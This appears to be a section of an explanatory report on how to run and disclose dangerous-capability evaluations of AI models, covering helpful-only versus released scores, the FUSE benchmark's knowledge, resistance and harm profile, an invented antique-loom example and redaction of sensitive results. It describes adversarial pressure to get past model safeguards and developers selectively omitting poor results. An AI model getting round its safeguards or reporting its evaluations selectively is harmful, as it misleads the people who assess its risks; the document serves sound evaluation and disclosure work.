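McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a change that readers need to know about. When OpenAI evaluated o3, it turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but readers can't directly compare o3's result with scores on the original version.

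Another example from McCaslin and colleagues gives a reason to report both the released and the helpful-only scores. In two chemical and biological tests on an earlier OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. They suggest that training the model to comply may have damaged its performance. An evaluator who tested the helpful-only version alone could have underestimated the model.

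Carro and colleagues criticise recent system cards from some of the largest developers for including very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks, whether they ran others that they didn't report, or whether test questions had appeared in the training data. A developer could therefore describe the elicitation for every published test in full and still mislead readers by leaving out the tests with the worst results.

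OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes closer to meeting the requirements on the list, because it reports results for the released, anti-refusal and specialist versions separately and states the assumed attacker's budget.

### Separate scores for knowledge, resistance and harm

*FUSE* gives each model a profile with separate entries for its knowledge, how well it resists misuse, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. It deliberately provides no single number for ranking models by danger, though a reader may want one even when the report discloses every condition.

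The knowledge entry comes from 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. The developers use item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes into account how hard each question is:

chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − model's knowledge))

The 0.25 allows for guessing. If a model's knowledge equals a question's difficulty, it has a 62.5 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its knowledge is one unit above the difficulty, the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

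To measure resistance, another model puts increasing pressure on the tested model over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. A judge model then scores each conversation out of 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance. For harm, each tested model receives 200 open-ended requests. When the model complies, the judge scores how usable its answer is, again out of 100. The profile reports this severity score alongside the share of requests that produced no compliant answer.

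The developers say these entries should be "read one by one and never summed". One reason is that they have different units. The knowledge entry is on a statistical scale with no fixed maximum, while the others are judges' points and a percentage. A higher score also means more danger for knowledge but less for resistance.

They do calculate one product outside the profile:

expected harm per request = share of requests that get a compliant answer × average severity of those answers

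Suppose one model complies with 5 per cent of requests and its answers have an average severity of 80, while another complies with 20 per cent and its answers average 20. Both have an expected harm of 4 points. But an attacker who finds a reliable way past the safeguards gets answers of severity 80 from the first model and only 20 from the second.

A single score would have hidden several differences in the results for twelve commercial models. Resistance ranged from 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and the models that resisted best didn't give less usable answers when they complied. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every developer's family of models, but severity didn't fall steadily.

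The knowledge entry still doesn't isolate what is in the weights. An empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks questions can hide knowledge the model has. The developers count an empty reply as a successful refusal when they measure resistance, though they also publish versions of that score that separate the model from the filter. Also, only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specifically hazardous subjects, while the rest test the science a person would need first.

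The judge's rankings are also more reliable than its absolute scores. On average, it scored resistance 23.8 points higher and harm 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. The profile covers what someone can get through a developer's ordinary service, so it leaves out fine-tuning and long tasks that a model carries out alone.

### One model under six conditions

The table below is an invented report on one model, tested on 400 short-answer questions about setting up antique looms. The correct answers come from a museum's manuals, which aren't online. Professional weavers who could use the web but not the manuals scored 65 per cent, and the museum had decided beforehand to use their score as its threshold. The model attempted each question once, and every condition after the first used a helpful-only version.

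| Condition | Score | 95% interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, question only | 12% | 9–16% | People who simply ask will seldom get a correct answer. The model refused 260 questions, so this is weak evidence about its ability. |
| Helpful-only, question only | 31% | 27–36% | Without refusals, the model can answer at least this many from its weights. |
| Open-book, with the right manual page | 82% | 78–85% | The model can use the manual. What it knew beforehand remains unknown. |
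| Web search and a calculator, up to 50 steps | 58% | 53–63% | The model can reach at least this score with these tools and this budget. |
| Light training on 20 questions about typewriters | 47% | 42–52% | The training contained nothing about looms, so the improvement probably came from existing knowledge. |
| Heavy training on 50,000 passages about looms | 74% | 69–78% | Someone with the weights, this data and this budget could reach at least this score. Training may have taught much of it. |

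A developer could report only the first row, where the model scored 12 per cent, far below professional weavers. A critic could report only the third, where it scored 82 per cent and beat them. Both figures are correct, but neither is a general measure of the model. The average of the six scores, about 51 per cent, doesn't describe any situation in which someone would use the model.

The third row also compares the model unfairly with the weavers, who didn't have the manual. If museum volunteers with no weaving experience scored 90 per cent with the right page and no model, the model's 82 per cent would be no evidence that it helps anyone who already has the page. The evaluator should print the baseline for each condition next to the model's score, but leave out the baseline where the people and the model had different help.

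The report also needs to include the control runs that don't have their own rows. The helpful-only model scores 30 per cent when given a page from a typewriter manual, so the gain in the third row came from the content of the loom manual. For the fourth row, the logs would show how many answers the model found on the web and how many it worked out itself.

The decision depends on which row matches the planned release. If the museum hosts the model and users can't train it, the row with tools is a reasonable guide to what someone could do after getting past the refusals. Its whole interval is below the 65 per cent threshold. But if the museum allows a margin of 10 points for under-elicitation, as the EU code's safety margin might require, the score of 58 per cent is too close to the threshold. If the museum wants to publish the weights, the heavily trained score applies, and its whole interval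 is above the threshold.

The report should also say that nobody tested the heavily trained model with the manual or with tools. Either combination might score above 82 per cent, so the highest figure in the table is a lower bound.

### When disclosure could help an attacker

Attackers can also read whatever the report publishes. Most of the items, such as a token limit or the number of attempts, are of little use to them, so the danger is small. Publishing the exact prompts that got past safeguards, the training data, or the questions and answers is riskier.

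McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The public report then includes a statement from that party. Their sample of a redacted biology question removes the organism and the laboratory steps but keeps the kind of task, the approximate length of the missing steps and the question's difficulty ranking. *FUSE* similarly publishes scores for individual questions but restricts access to its dual-use prompts and the models' answers.

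The removed information can go in a restricted annex. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use when outsiders handle sensitive material, including reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each person opened. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it, and they take company staff time.

Sometimes the result itself could help an attacker. If the fifth row of the loom table concerned a weapon, it would reveal that 20 harmless examples bring out a good deal of hidden knowledge. The public version could say that the evaluator tried light training and whether the score crossed the threshold. The score itself and the training data could go in the annex.

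Readers then have to rely on the person who read the annex. The statement should therefore say what that person saw, whether they ran any tests, and whether the developer could edit or approve their account, as OpenAI could with METR's review of gpt-oss. The public report should also mark each removal and give the reason. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the developer left out a training budget for safety reasons or commercial ones.

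### A minimum set of conditions

The other objection is cost. If the loom evaluator made five attempts at each of the 400 questions in all six conditions, she would need 12,000 attempts. At $10 each, the average AISI paid in its long cyber tests, they would cost $120,000, not counting any training. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers also prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules. Their standard lets a developer describe just once any settings that several tests share, and it comes with a three-page template.

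Describing the conditions costs little once the tests are over. Most of the expense is in running them, and for many decisions the evaluator can manage with four:

1. The released version with its safeguards on, to show what an ordinary user gets.
2. A helpful-only version with no documents or tools, to show what it can do from its weights.
3. The same version with the documents, tools and budget that the assumed attacker would have.
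4. A fine-tuned version, if users can train the model or will have the weights.

The first two help separate refusal from inability, and the third shows what outside help adds. If the third already crosses the danger threshold, the evaluator has enough evidence to restrict the model and can postpone the fourth. If it stays below the threshold and the developer plans to publish the weights, the fine-tuned version is the most important one to include.

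She can also save money by running an expensive condition on fewer questions. On 100 randomly chosen loom questions, the heavily trained model's score of 74 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points. That interval would include the 65 per cent threshold, so she would have to add questions or treat the model as above it. If the score had been 30 per cent, 100 questions would have been enough to place it below the threshold.

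Minor updates may need less testing and reporting. The EU code allows lighter tests at intermediate points in development, and signatories can omit outside evaluations and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. But the comparison also depends on elicitation, because if the company reuses prompts it developed for the old model, the new one may appear no more capable simply because nobody has looked for prompts that suit it.
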